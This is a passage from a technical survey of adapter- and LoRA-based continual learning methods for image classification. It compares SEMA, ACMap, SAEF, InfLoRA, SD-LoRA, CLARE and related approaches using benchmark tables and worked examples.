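When the model uses only the top adapter, final accuracy is higher than selection accuracy on both datasets. On ImageNet-A, the model classifies 57.63% of images correctly but picks the right adapter for only 51.28%, so at least 6% of images get the right label from a wrong adapter. Multiplying selection accuracy by the accuracy with the right adapter would predict a final accuracy of just 43%.

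Picking one adapter also does worse than blending the top half, even though blending gives the right adapter a much smaller share of the weight. If the allocator ranks the right adapter second, the blend still includes it, but picking only the top one leaves it out. The other adapters are useful too. When Tan and colleagues removed the right adapter from the blend, accuracy was still 59.14% on ImageNet-R and 41.73% on ImageNet-A.

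In the last row, using the right adapter for each image scores 23 points higher than the best blend on ImageNet-R and 24 points higher on ImageNet-A. Better task prediction could narrow this gap, but some of it may be out of reach for any selection method, because identifying an image's task can be as hard as telling apart two similar classes from different tasks.

Tan and colleagues also counted the images whose predicted labels changed when they replaced equal weights with their competition between adapters. On ImageNet-A, the switch corrected 72 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. On ImageNet-R, it corrected 381 and made 21 wrong, a net gain of 360 images, or six percentage points on 6,000 test images. The accuracies in the table differ by only 2.1 points, so the ImageNet-R counts probably come from a different run or setup.

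The full version of NoFA-BC also averages in the ridge classifier's class scores. This raises accuracy from 72.97% to 74.67% on ImageNet-R in 40 tasks, and from 60.50% to 64.06% on ImageNet-A. As with RanPAC, a sizeable part of the result comes from a good classifier on features from the first task's adapter. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, NoFA-BC reaches 89.21%, 1.4 points below what Wang and colleagues report for RanPAC.

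More tasks can make selection harder, but how similar they are also matters. In Tan and colleagues' rerun of MoTE on ImageNet-R, final accuracy fell from 76.39% with 10 tasks to 65.43% with 40. EASE's accuracy fell about half as much, from 76.17% to 70.58%. Having more adapters may not be the only cause, since each adapter also had fewer images and classes to learn from.

*Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings* (2026) studies adapters chosen by text embeddings. It reports a selection accuracy of 89.7% with 44 tasks, with little change beyond about 20 adapters. Errors occurred mostly among related tasks, so adding unrelated tasks caused few new errors. The random splits of ImageNet-R lack this separation because they scatter similar classes across tasks. Some newer methods therefore merge the adapters of related tasks, in one case into a tree.

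A separate adapter for every task may not be necessary. On ImageNet-R split into 40 tasks, Tan and colleagues found that NoFA-BC reached 73.87% with five adapters and 74.58% with ten, compared with 74.67% with all 40.

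## Grouping and reusing related adapters: SEMA, ACMap and SAEF

If five or ten adapters do almost as well as 40, many adapters in a flat collection probably overlap. Liu and colleagues object that such a collection doesn't take into account how tasks are related. A task about dogs and a task about cats probably need similar features, such as those for fur and ears, but each adapter learns them from scratch. EASE and TUNA also run every adapter on every image, so a photograph of a dog goes through the adapter trained on trucks.

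Liu and colleagues also argue against having all tasks share one module equally, because a dog task should share more with a cat task than with a truck task. Their method, SAEF (semantic-guided adaptive expert forest), therefore arranges the adapters in trees of related tasks. Two earlier methods limit the number of adapters in simpler ways. SEMA adds an adapter only when new data look unfamiliar, and ACMap averages all the adapters into one.

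### SEMA's test for unfamiliar data

*Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEMA, which pairs each adapter with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder trains on the same vectors as its adapter, so it reconstructs similar vectors well and unfamiliar ones badly.

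Some autoencoders have larger errors than others even on familiar data. SEMA therefore standardizes the error r on a new vector, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the errors on the autoencoder's own training data:

z = (r − μ) / σ

When a task arrives, SEMA goes through the task's images once. It adds an adapter to a block if the z-scores from all of that block's autoencoders exceed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the block has one adapter for aerial scenes and one for pets. A flower image might get a z-score of 4 from the aerial autoencoder. If the pet autoencoder has a mean error of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an error of 2.3 on the flower gives a z-score of 0.6. This is below the threshold, so SEMA adds nothing. An error of 3.0 would give a z-score of 2, and SEMA would add an adapter because both z-scores would exceed the threshold.

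SEMA works from the shallower blocks to the deeper ones and adds at most one adapter per block for each task. By default, only the last three of the 12 blocks can gain an adapter. If none of them does, the model reuses its existing adapters for that task.

In each block, a small router decides how to mix the adapters:

x_out = MLP(x) + Σ_k w_k f_k(x)

Here f_k(x) is the correction from adapter k. The router computes one score per adapter from x, and a softmax turns these scores into the weights w_k. When SEMA adds an adapter, it trains the router's new entries and freezes the old ones.

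This weighting can change the features of old images, which EASE keeps fixed. Suppose two adapters score 2 and 1 on an old image, giving them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a third adapter is added and scores 1 on that image, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the image's features change even though every old parameter is frozen.

Wang, Lu and colleagues compared SEMA with a version that adds adapters to all three blocks for every task. The table gives the added parameters in millions and the final accuracy in percent.

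| Dataset | Tasks | Every task: parameters | Every task: accuracy | SEMA: parameters | SEMA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 1.07 | 86.86 | 0.65 | 86.98 |
| ImageNet-R | 20 | 1.90 | 74.08 | 0.62 | 74.53 |
| ImageNet-A | 20 | 1.90 | 52.80 | 0.56 | 53.32 |
| VTAB | 5 | 0.65 | 89.09 | 0.55 | 89.64 |

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, SEMA needs less than a third of the parameters. Its accuracy is higher on all four datasets, but only by 0.12 to 0.55 points. On CIFAR-100, SEMA's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.57 points over five seeds. Reusing adapters therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy here, but the evidence that it raises accuracy is weak. Dopico-Castro and colleagues measured lower scores for SEMA in a rerun, a conflict discussed below with the published rankings.

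The clearest example of reuse comes from VTAB. With expansion limited to the last block, SEMA added adapters for the first three tasks and none for the last two. It relied heavily on the aerial-scene adapter for satellite land-use images, and for flowers it relied more on the pet adapter than on the others.

However, when SEMA used only one adapter at a time, choosing the one with the highest router weight instead of a random one made little difference. The highest-weighted adapter gave 88.61% on VTAB and a random one gave 88.51%, and the two were within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNet-A. The router's weighted mixture of adapters did better, by 1.0 points on VTAB and 2.8 on ImageNet-A.

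Sharing adapters should help most when a task has few images. Wang, Lu and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from one VTAB task, and SEMA finished at 81.33%, against 78.37% for EASE. When they did this to two tasks, SEMA led by 1.2 points. On ImageNet-A, where they kept only 10% or 20% of the images in every task, EASE was slightly ahead. The results may differ because VTAB has related tasks while the ImageNet-A split is random, though the experiments also removed data in different ways.

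### ACMap's running average

After training each task's adapter A_t, ACMap updates a running average, which is the only adapter it uses at test time:

Ā_t = (1 − 1/t) Ā_{t−1} + (1/t) A_t

Averaging separately trained networks often fails because they can solve a problem equally well with very different weights. To keep the adapters similar, ACMap starts each later one from the trained weights of the first. The ACMap paper checked this by mixing three successive adapters in varying proportions and measuring the test error. The mixtures had low error on most datasets but not on VTAB, probably because of its oversized satellite task.

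Each merge changes the model's features, so the old prototypes become outdated. ACMap estimates the change using images from the current classes, which it can run through both the old merged adapter and the new one. It averages the shifts in the current classes' prototypes and adds this average to every old prototype from a given task.

Suppose the lion's prototype moves from (4, 0) to (5, 1) and the truck's from (0, 4) to (1, 3). The average shift is (1, 0), so ACMap moves a cat prototype from (3, 1) to (4, 1). It moves the dog prototype by the same amount, so it can't correct for a merge that brings cats and dogs closer together. ACMap must also keep the earlier merged adapters during training to calculate these shifts, though it needs only the latest one at test time.

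On ImageNet-R split into 40 tasks, ACMap reached 70.49% final accuracy, almost the same as EASE's 70.58%. It classified the test images in 23.5 seconds, 39 times as fast as EASE. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, ACMap was two points more accurate than EASE, at 87.81%. Keeping the adapters separate therefore gave EASE little or no advantage in accuracy on these two benchmarks.

Most of the adapters also contributed little to the average. When ACMap stopped merging after five of the 40 ImageNet-R tasks, it still reached 69.87% accuracy. The fortieth adapter has a weight of only 1/40, so it can hardly change the average.

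RanPAC remained more accurate than ACMap in the ACMap paper's own ten-task runs, scoring 91.5% versus 89.3% on CIFAR-100 and 77.4% versus 73.5% on ImageNet-R.

For collections like VTAB, the paper suggests keeping a bank of adapters and selecting the relevant ones. *One Adapter for All* keeps a single adapter but changes the merging step to account for differences in task size. *Dynamical Adapter Fusion* (2026) merges each new adapter into a global adapter and uses only the global one at test time. A single merged adapter avoids the need for selection, but it can't share more between related classes, such as dogs and cats, than between unrelated ones, such as dogs and trucks.

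### How SAEF builds its trees

SAEF starts with a separate adapter for every task. It trains them with an orthogonality penalty like TUNA's, so the dog adapter doesn't help the cat adapter learn, and the penalty even pushes the two apart. All the sharing comes from merging the finished adapters:

1. SAEF puts each class name into the phrase "a photo of a …" and encodes it with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It averages the resulting vectors over the classes in each task.
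2. It groups the tasks with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each task to the cluster with the nearest mean. To choose the number of clusters, K, it uses the silhouette score, which is high when tasks are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the next.
3. It describes each task by the mean features of its images under the first task's adapter. Within each cluster, it finds the two tasks with the most similar means and merges their adapters into a parent. The parent takes their place, and SAEF repeats the step until one adapter, the root of the tree, is left.
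4. It merges the roots of all the trees into one global adapter.

If a cluster contains tasks about dogs, cats and birds, SAEF might merge the dog and cat adapters first, then merge the result with the bird adapter. The finished tree would have five adapters, three of them for single tasks.

Building the trees takes a few seconds for ten tasks and needs no old images, because SAEF can compute each task's mean features while the data is still available. However, SAEF needs meaningful class names and a second pre-trained model to encode them. Storage also nearly doubles, since ten tasks in two clusters require eight merged adapters inside the trees and one global adapter in addition to the ten task adapters.

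The published details conflict on how the trees grow. Liu and colleagues describe the trees as balanced and say they favor merging adapters at the same level. In their tests on ImageNet-R, merging the most similar pair regardless of level gave the lowest accuracy of the versions compared. Yet their pseudocode always merges the most similar pair and has no rule to keep the tree balanced.

### A merging rule that keeps the largest weight

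For each weight, SAEF combines the values θ_i and θ_j of two adapters as follows:

θ_parent = sign(θ_i + θ_j) × max(|θ_i|, |θ_j|)

The sum has the sign of whichever value is larger in magnitude, so the rule keeps that value. TUNA's rule gives the same result for two adapters. For example, both rules merge 0.6 and −0.9 into −0.9.

The rules differ for three or more adapters. For weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.9, TUNA's rule gives 0.6, as before. SAEF's formula also gives a positive sign, because the weights sum to 0.2, but it uses the largest magnitude among all three, 0.9. The result is +0.9, even though the adapter with that magnitude had a weight of −0.9.

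SAEF can produce such a value only when it merges three or more roots into the global adapter, because merges inside a tree always involve two adapters. It chose two clusters on ImageNet-R, and the published speed calculations imply two on CIFAR-100, so the problem did not arise on either dataset.

Merging in pairs gives a different result. Combining 0.6 and 0.5 gives 0.6, and combining that with −0.9 gives −0.9. Any other order also ends at −0.9, because merging two values always keeps the one with the larger magnitude. With two trees, each weight in the global adapter is therefore the largest-magnitude value from any task, however SAEF groups the tasks. The grouping affects only the merged adapters inside the trees.

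### Searching the trees

To classify an image, SAEF starts at the root of each tree, compares the predictions of the two adapters below it, and moves to the one with the lower entropy. It continues until it reaches an adapter for a single task. It then averages the class probabilities from the global adapter and from every adapter on the chosen paths, with the weights

w_n = exp(−H_n / τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j / τ)

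H_n is the entropy of adapter n's prediction, and τ is a temperature, normally 1. With τ = 1, three adapters with entropies of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 would get weights of 0.47, 0.35 and 0.17. A lower temperature gives low-entropy adapters more weight, but final accuracy on ImageNet-R stayed between 79.78% and 80.08% as τ varied from 0.1 to 1.

This entropy-based search can choose the wrong adapters, as TUNA can. Averaging over the path limits the damage because the merged adapters near the root still contribute. However, SAEF follows a path in every tree, so a photograph of a dog also goes through adapters from the vehicle tree. Those adapters have less influence only if their predictions are less confident.

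### Accuracy against TUNA and RanPAC

The table compares final accuracy in percent. The SAEF scores are from Liu and colleagues, and the RanPAC and TUNA scores are from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-A, 10 tasks | ObjectNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 90.62 | 77.94 | 61.82 | 62.02 |
| TUNA | 90.74 | 79.42 | 64.78 | 66.32 |
| SAEF | 90.60 | 80.02 | 64.91 | 66.58 |

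Liu and colleagues write that SAEF has the highest average and final accuracy on all four datasets, but in their table RanPAC's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 0.02 points higher. The difference is negligible, but it means SAEF's 20 adapters and their trees did no better there than RanPAC's single adapter with a good classifier.

They also leave TUNA out of the table, although it is the method most similar to SAEF. SAEF's final accuracy is 0.14 points below TUNA's on CIFAR-100 and 0.13 to 0.60 points above it on the other datasets. TUNA's average accuracy is higher on ImageNet-A (73.78% against 73.39%) and on ObjectNet (by 0.08 points). These gaps are too small to rank the two methods, since the main results for both come from a single class order.

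On ImageNet-R, Liu and colleagues also averaged results over five class orders, and SAEF still outperformed the methods they compared it with, which makes its lead more credible.

SAEF's ablation on ImageNet-R started with a flat collection of adapters, using the highest class score from any of them. Arranging the adapters in one tree raised average accuracy. Adding entropy-guided search and weighting raised it further, as did splitting the tree into two clusters. The search step improved accuracy more than the single tree did, but part of that gain may come from relying on confident adapters, which also helped TUNA's flat collection.

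### The gain in speed

The benefit of the trees is much clearer in computing time. Liu and colleagues compared SAEF with a flat structure on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. They also tested early stopping, which ends the search down a tree once an adapter's entropy falls below a threshold.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Adapters on each path | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat structure | 94.44 | – | 2,775 |
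| SAEF, full search | 94.53 | 4.04 | 1,347 |
| SAEF, threshold 1 | 94.24 | 1.19 | 500 |
| SAEF, threshold 2 | 93.96 | 1.00 | 443 |

The full search halves the time but adds only 0.09 points of accuracy. With a threshold of 1, SAEF is 5.5 times as fast as the flat structure and 0.2 points less accurate. The flat structure's average accuracy of 94.44% is exactly what Wang and colleagues report for TUNA on this split, so the flat structure may be TUNA under another name.

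With a threshold of 2, the search stops at the root of each tree. The model then uses three merged adapters (the two roots and the global one) and no single-task adapters. Searching the rest of the trees raises average accuracy by only 0.57 points. ACMap uses one merged adapter instead of three and reaches 92.04% on the same benchmark, though it also has a different classifier.

Liu and colleagues calculate that the full search should be 2.2 times as fast as the flat structure, close to the measured 2.1. They count the global adapter and two paths of 4.04 adapters each, or about nine passes compared with 20 for the flat structure. But choosing between two adapters requires running both, as their pseudocode does. Counting the rejected adapters brings the total to about 15 passes, which would make SAEF 1.3 times as fast. The measured time suggests that the implementation avoids some of this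 work or that the flat structure does more than one pass per adapter. With early stopping, the search makes few choices, so both ways of counting give nearly the same total.

### Whether shuffled tasks have relations to exploit

Liu and colleagues argue for SAEF using examples such as a dog task and a cat task, but their benchmarks contain no such tasks because they shuffle the classes before dividing them. A CIFAR-100 task might consist of otters, tulips, buses, clocks and mushrooms, and its average text embedding would represent none of them well.

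Larger tasks are even more alike. Suppose half of 200 classes are animals and half are vehicles. If a random split puts 20 classes in each task, about three quarters of the tasks will have between 8 and 12 animals. K-means can still divide these tasks into a group with slightly more animals and one with slightly more vehicles. SAEF must choose at least two clusters, even if the difference between them is meaningless, because the silhouette score isn't defined for a single cluster. On ImageNet-R it chose two, the minimum.

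Chance differences between tasks could still be useful, and two clusters did better than one in the ImageNet-R ablation. But Liu and colleagues don't report a control with randomly grouped tasks, so the gain could come from having more merged adapters to average rather than from putting related tasks together.

How classes are divided into tasks also affects flat collections of adapters. EASE lost up to 8.6 points when Dopico-Castro and colleagues spread each VTAB domain over several tasks, so that every task mixed several domains.

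SAEF would have more structure to use if each task contained similar classes, but such tasks also seem harder to learn in sequence. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) tested LwF on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and found considerably worse forgetting when similar classes shared a task than when the classes were in random or alphabetical order.

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, found a related pattern when they tested all 90 ways to divide six classes into three ordered tasks. Most methods were more accurate when successive tasks resembled each other, for example with apples in one task and pears in the next. Putting apples and pears in the same task made the tasks less alike and lowered accuracy. The accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest orders reached 20 points for one prompt method on CIFAR-100.

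*Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced GDDSG, which puts similar classes in different groups. It treats two classes as similar if their mean features are no further apart than the typical spread of images within the more varied class. It links similar classes in a graph, then assigns classes to groups so that no two linked classes share a group. Each group has its own ridge regression classifier on random features, like RanPAC's.

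Cats and dogs therefore go into different groups, whereas SAEF would put a cat task and a dog task in the same tree. Lai, Li and colleagues base this grouping on a mathematical result for linear models, in which accuracy depends less on the order of tasks when the tasks differ more. The grouping makes classification within each group easier, but telling a cat from a dog then depends on identifying the right group. SAEF doesn't face quite the same trade-off, because it groups whole tasks and every adapter scores all the classes.

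Liu and colleagues report no results for SAEF on CIFAR-100 or VTAB, though CIFAR-100 would allow a direct test of its central idea. The dataset's 100 classes belong to 20 broader categories of five, so each category could form one task. Some of these tasks would be closely related, such as those for large carnivores and large herbivores, and others would have little in common. VTAB would also be a natural choice, since SEMA found related tasks there.

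## Reserving part of one adapter for each task: InfLoRA, SD-LoRA and CLARE

ACMap and SAEF train a separate adapter for every task and handle conflicts between the adapters only when merging them. InfLoRA, SD-LoRA and CLARE instead accumulate changes in a single model and restrict what each new task can alter. A test image needs only one pass through that model, with no adapter to choose.

### Low-rank updates

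InfLoRA and SD-LoRA build on low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. LoRA adds a correction to an existing weight matrix instead of a side path around the MLP. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, LoRA changes the output to

x W + x W_down W_up = x (W + W_down W_up)

W stays frozen. As in an adapter, the two small matrices reduce the input to r numbers and then expand it again, and the correction starts at zero. If W is 768 × 768 and r is 10, the two matrices together have 15,360 entries, or 2.6% as many as W. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting to a new task changes the weights along only a few directions. On GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide, they found that an r of one or two could be enough.

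LoRA has no ReLU between its two matrices, so a developer can add their product to W after training, and the layer then runs as fast as it did without LoRA. Adapters like those in EASE can't be merged into the backbone this way. But a merged update affects every image, including those from old tasks.

### InfLoRA avoids directions that old tasks use

An ordinary LoRA update trained on cows can change the outputs for cats, much as fine-tuning does. InfLoRA (Liang and Li, 2024) chooses W_down before each task, keeps it fixed and trains only W_up. Each column of W_down is a direction, and x W_down measures how far an input x extends along each one. If all the columns are at right angles to an old input, x W_down is zero, so changing W_up cannot affect the layer's output for that input.

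The overlap formula from the early networks shows the same thing. One training step on a new input changes the output for an old one by

−η × (x_new W_down · x_old W_down) × g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. In ordinary training, the dot product would compare the whole inputs. Suppose an old input is (3, 1, 0) and a new one is (3, 1, 2). Their full dot product is 10, so training on the new input would disturb the old one. If W_down contains only the direction (0, 0, 1), the two inputs become 0 and 2. Their product is zero, but the layer can still learn from the new input.

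For each layer, InfLoRA takes these steps:

1. It runs the new task's images through the model and collects the layer's inputs.
2. It removes the part of these inputs that lies along directions stored from old tasks.
3. It uses the r strongest directions in what remains as the columns of W_down.
4. It trains W_up, adds the finished update to W, and stores the main directions of the new task's inputs.

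InfLoRA protects old tasks only approximately, because it stores only the main directions of their inputs, and real inputs also vary slightly along many others. Storing more directions would protect old tasks better but leave less room for new ones, and the free space already shrinks with every task.

Liang and Li tested the choice of directions on ImageNet-R. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

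| Directions in W_down | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.38 | 56.17 |
| Strongest for the new task | 57.91 | 40.73 |
| Random, avoiding old tasks | 74.61 | 68.79 |
| Strongest for the new task, avoiding old tasks | 75.65 | 71.01 |

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the old tasks' directions. Without this, picking the new task's strongest directions is much worse than picking at random, presumably because the same few directions are strongest for images from all tasks.

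Many of InfLoRA's remaining errors come from its classifier. When Liang and Li retrained the classifier on synthetic features of all classes, as MOS and SLCA do, final accuracy after ten tasks rose from 75.65% to 79.78% on ImageNet-R and from 86.51% to 91.59% on CIFAR-100.

### Directions that nobody uses

Directions that old images hardly use may be just as useless for new ones. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet-A, split into ten tasks, in *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning*. They measured the share of the inputs' squared length that lay along directions old tasks hardly used, then divided the share for new inputs by the share for old inputs. The ratio was close to 1, so these directions were about as inactive for new images as for old ones. They also prove that, with W_down fixed, the amount one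 training step on an image can change that image's output is proportional to the squared length of x W_down. Training along inactive directions therefore changes the layer's output very little.

LoDA picks the directions with the highest ratio of activity for the new task to activity for old ones. It would choose a direction with an activity of 5 for the new task and 0.5 for old ones over a direction with 0.01 for both, although the first disturbs old images more. In a comparison that changed only the rule for choosing directions, LoDA's rule reached 79.22% on ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, and InfLoRA's reached 75.15%. On ImageNet-A, the scores were 59.89% and 57.10%.

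LoDA also trains a second update along directions that old and new tasks both use strongly, which InfLoRA tries to avoid. To limit the harm to old tasks, it shrinks this update afterwards, multiplying the part along each direction by

γ = 3 E_new / (3 E_new + E_old)

E_new and E_old are the total activity of the new task and of all old tasks along that direction. If every task is equally active, γ is 0.75 for the second task and 0.25 for the tenth, so each later task has less influence on the shared directions. With both updates and a modified training procedure, LoDA reached 81.93% accuracy on ImageNet-R split into ten tasks and 78.96% with 20 tasks.

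### SD-LoRA keeps old directions and resizes them

SD-LoRA, introduced by Wu, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *SD-LoRA*, separates each update's direction from its size. After t tasks, a weight matrix is

W + α_1 D_1 + α_2 D_2 + … + α_t D_t

Here "direction" means a whole update matrix. Task k's direction D_k is its product W_down W_up divided by its overall length, and the number α_k sets the update's size. During task t, the model trains D_t and all the sizes α_1 to α_t, but keeps D_1 to D_{t−1} frozen. If training on a later task raises α_1 from 2 to 2.5, the first task's update becomes stronger for every image. The features of old inputs can therefore change even though the earlier directions are frozen, and SD-LoRA has no rule like InfLoRA's to keep that change small.

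This can work if different tasks need similar changes. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same backbone separately on five ImageNet-R tasks, and the five resulting sets of weights were closer to each other than to the original. They then kept only the first task's direction and trained only its size and the classifier on later tasks. Over ten tasks, average accuracy was 80.63%, compared with 82.04% for the full method and 76.32% for a single direction retrained on each task. The learned sizes were also larger for early directions than for late ones. Like ACMap, which lost little when merging stopped after five of 40 tasks, SD-LoRA seems to learn most of the useful changes from the first few tasks.

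On ImageNet-R in 20 tasks, SD-LoRA finished at 75.26% and InfLoRA at 69.89%. Wu and colleagues tested no sequence longer than 20 tasks.

If tasks need such similar changes, perhaps they can share one set of directions. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) presents Share, a method that keeps a small common set of directions for each layer and stores only a few coefficients per task. After learning a task, Share reconstructs every earlier update from its coefficients, finds the directions that best fit the old and new updates together, and recalculates all the coefficients. Compressing the updates this way loses some information. On six language tasks, Share averaged 78.69 points, against 83.43 for separate LoRA updates. Most of the gap came from one task, on which Share scored 68.38 and separate updates scored 86.76.

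Kaushik and colleagues report that Share reaches 94.20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the same accuracy they list for a model trained on all the classes at once. However, Share's formula uses each task's own coefficients for that task's images. In class-incremental learning, the model would first have to determine which coefficients to use, just as MOS and TUNA have to determine which adapter to use. If the test supplied the right coefficients, the 94.20% would be a task-incremental result.

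### How CLARE picks its weights

CLARE reserves individual weights instead of directions. It uses one ordinary adapter with a bottleneck of 64 in each of the 12 blocks, which gives 12 × 2 × 768 × 64 = 1,179,648 weights, leaving out biases. At first all of them are free. For each task, CLARE does the following:

1. It trains all the free weights for five passes over the data, with a penalty on how far they move.
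2. It ranks the free weights by how far they moved and selects the top 5%, wherever they are in the network.
3. It resets the adapter to its state before step 1.
4. It trains only the selected weights, along with the classifier, for 20 passes without the penalty. It then freezes those weights for good.

The penalty in step 1 is an L1 penalty:

λ Σ_j |θ_j − θ_j,start|

An L1 penalty pulls every weight back towards its starting value with the same force, however little the weight has moved. A weight therefore leaves its starting value only if moving it lowers the classification loss by more than λ per unit of movement. If λ were 0.1, a weight whose movement lowered the loss at a rate of 0.3 would move, and one with a rate of 0.05 would stay. The squared penalty in EWC pulls more weakly as a weight nears its old value, so small, unimportant changes survive.

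The penalty also holds back useful weights, so CLARE resets them and trains again without it. In a version that trained only once and kept the weights that had changed most, final accuracy over 100 tasks fell from 66.88% to 63.09%.

### Five percent of what remains

Let F_t be the number of free weights before task t, and N the total. Each task takes 5% of the free weights and leaves 95%, so

F_{t+1} = 0.95 F_t

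Since F_1 = N, it follows that F_t = 0.95^(t−1) N. After T tasks, 0.95^T of the adapter is still free, so the share in use is

1 − 0.95^T

| Task | Weights it receives | Share of the adapter used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59,000 | 5% |
| 10 | 37,000 | 40% |
| 20 | 22,000 | 64% |
| 50 | 4,800 | 92% |
| 100 | 370 | 99.4% |

If every task took 5% of the whole adapter, the free weights would run out after 20 tasks. CLARE's schedule lasts much longer, but the hundredth task gets only 1/160 as many weights as the first. The schedule gives every task at least one weight while any are left, so this adapter would be full after about 235 tasks. *CLARE* suggests starting a new adapter or widening the old one at that point, but does not test either.

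Few weights seem to be enough for late tasks. On ImageNet-R split into 50 tasks, widening the bottleneck from 16 to 128, which gives every task eight times as many weights, raised final accuracy only from 76.41% to 76.65%.

The share that each task takes matters more. Over 100 tasks, accuracy was 0.4 points lower when each task took 2.5% of the remaining weights instead of 5%, 1.3 points lower at 1%, and 7.6 points lower at 10%. At 10%, the hundredth task would get only three or four weights, but early tasks would also change twice as many as at 5%, so the shortage for late tasks may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

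A version that gave every task the same share of the whole adapter finished at 53.17% over 100 tasks, even with the best of four shares between 1% and 10%. On ten tasks it was only 0.13 points below CLARE. Later tasks can reuse earlier tasks' weights in this version. At 5% each, 100 tasks would use each weight five times on average. The 13.7-point loss may therefore come from overwriting as much as from the size of each task's share.

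### Why frozen weights don't freeze the features

CLARE never changes a weight after its task ends, but the features of old images can still change, because every image passes through the whole adapter.

Suppose an adapter has two hidden units. After training on the cat task, the first unit adds 2 to some feature of a cat image, and the second adds nothing because its outgoing weight is still zero. Training on the cow task then sets that weight to 0.5 and leaves the first unit's weights unchanged. If the second unit's activation on the cat image is 4, it now adds 2 to the feature, and the total correction doubles from 2 to 4.

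Different tasks also share hidden units. Each unit has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, so if a task's 5% were spread evenly, it would include about 38 of each per unit. When a later task changes some of a unit's other incoming weights, the unit's response to cats changes too.

EASE doesn't have this problem, because it runs each old adapter separately. InfLoRA limits it by checking which directions old images use. CLARE doesn't check this and relies on each task changing few weights. Its features can still drift and leave the classifier out of date. The methods in the next section try to correct this.

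### Fifty and a hundred tasks

Most of the benchmarks described so far have too few classes for long task sequences. If CIFAR-100 were split into 100 tasks, each task would have only one class, so a model would have no classes to distinguish within a task. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (Lou, Fu and Yu, 2026) therefore introduces OmniBenchmark-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 190,000 images.

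The table gives final accuracy in percent from *CLARE*. Each task has four classes on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and ten on OmniBenchmark-1K.

| Method | ImageNet-R, 50 tasks | ImageNet-A, 50 tasks | OmniBenchmark-1K, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfLoRA | 62.62 | 38.70 | 27.01 |
| SD-LoRA | 63.28 | 41.28 | 28.15 |
| SEMA | 59.32 | 40.68 | 33.96 |
| EASE | 70.63 | 47.53 | 53.54 |
| APER | 64.83 | 48.58 | 62.24 |
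| CLARE | 76.52 | 57.98 | 66.88 |

CLARE leads on all three. On OmniBenchmark-1K, it finishes 4.64 points above APER and 13.34 above EASE.

APER stops training its adapter after the first task, but it beats EASE by almost nine points over 100 tasks. On ImageNet-R, EASE leads by six points. APER's first ImageNet-R task has only four classes and about 480 images, so its adapter learns little about cartoons and paintings. On the smaller OmniBenchmark, the unadapted backbone scored within about a point of APER, which suggests that new adapters help less there. EASE's scoring may also get worse at 100 tasks, because the other adapters together have almost ten times the weight of a class's own adapter.

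SD-LoRA's 28.15% comes from a single class order. Over three orders, it averaged 13.27% with a standard deviation of 12.83 points, while CLARE averaged 67.10% with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. Training SD-LoRA over 100 tasks is evidently unstable, which is a reason not to use it unchanged on long sequences. But these results are little evidence about whether separating direction from size could work there with other settings.

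CLARE's lead over APER is a weaker result than it looks because the comparison omits RanPAC. In separate tests on the smaller OmniBenchmark, RanPAC's accuracy after ten tasks was 5.5 points above APER's, a larger gap than CLARE's lead here. The comparison also omits TUNA and CaRE, which Lou and colleagues introduced along with the dataset. CaRE trains an adapter for each task, and each block selects and combines several of them. It finished 8.23 points above TUNA after 100 tasks, and Lou and colleagues also tested it on 301. All three of CaRE's developers also worked on CLARE, so a direct comparison should have been easy. Without one, it is unclear whether a single adapter can match the best collections of separate adapters over 100 tasks.

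On shorter sequences, CLARE is close to other recent methods but not always ahead. With ten tasks, it reaches 79.73% on ImageNet-R, just above TUNA's 79.42% and below LoDA's 81.93%. On ImageNet-A it scores 61.36%, lower than both TUNA and RanPAC. On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks it reaches 91.73%, about a point above those two methods. These scores come from different papers, so a gap of a point or less means little.

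CLARE's clearest practical advantage over EASE is that it needs only one pass per test image. Training CLARE on the 50-task ImageNet-A split took 4.37 hours on one graphics processor, about the same as SD-LoRA's 4.41 hours.

### Learned, random and missing masks

The set of weights that a task may change is called its mask. *CLARE* compares several ways of choosing it, with these final accuracies in percent:

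| Version | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | OmniBenchmark-1K, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask (CLARE) | 79.73 | 66.88 |
| Largest movements, no L1 penalty | 78.85 | 64.97 |
| Random mask | 79.22 | 61.23 |
| Separately trained, then merged | 32.33 | 11.03 |
| No mask | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Without a mask, every task can change the whole adapter, and accuracy on ImageNet-R falls to 0.23%. Guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%, so ordinary forgetting alone is very unlikely to explain the result. Zhou and colleagues trained a shared adapter without protection, and it still reached 40.28% on ImageNet-R after 40 tasks. The version without a mask probably failed to train properly, which would make it a poor measure of how much the mask helps.

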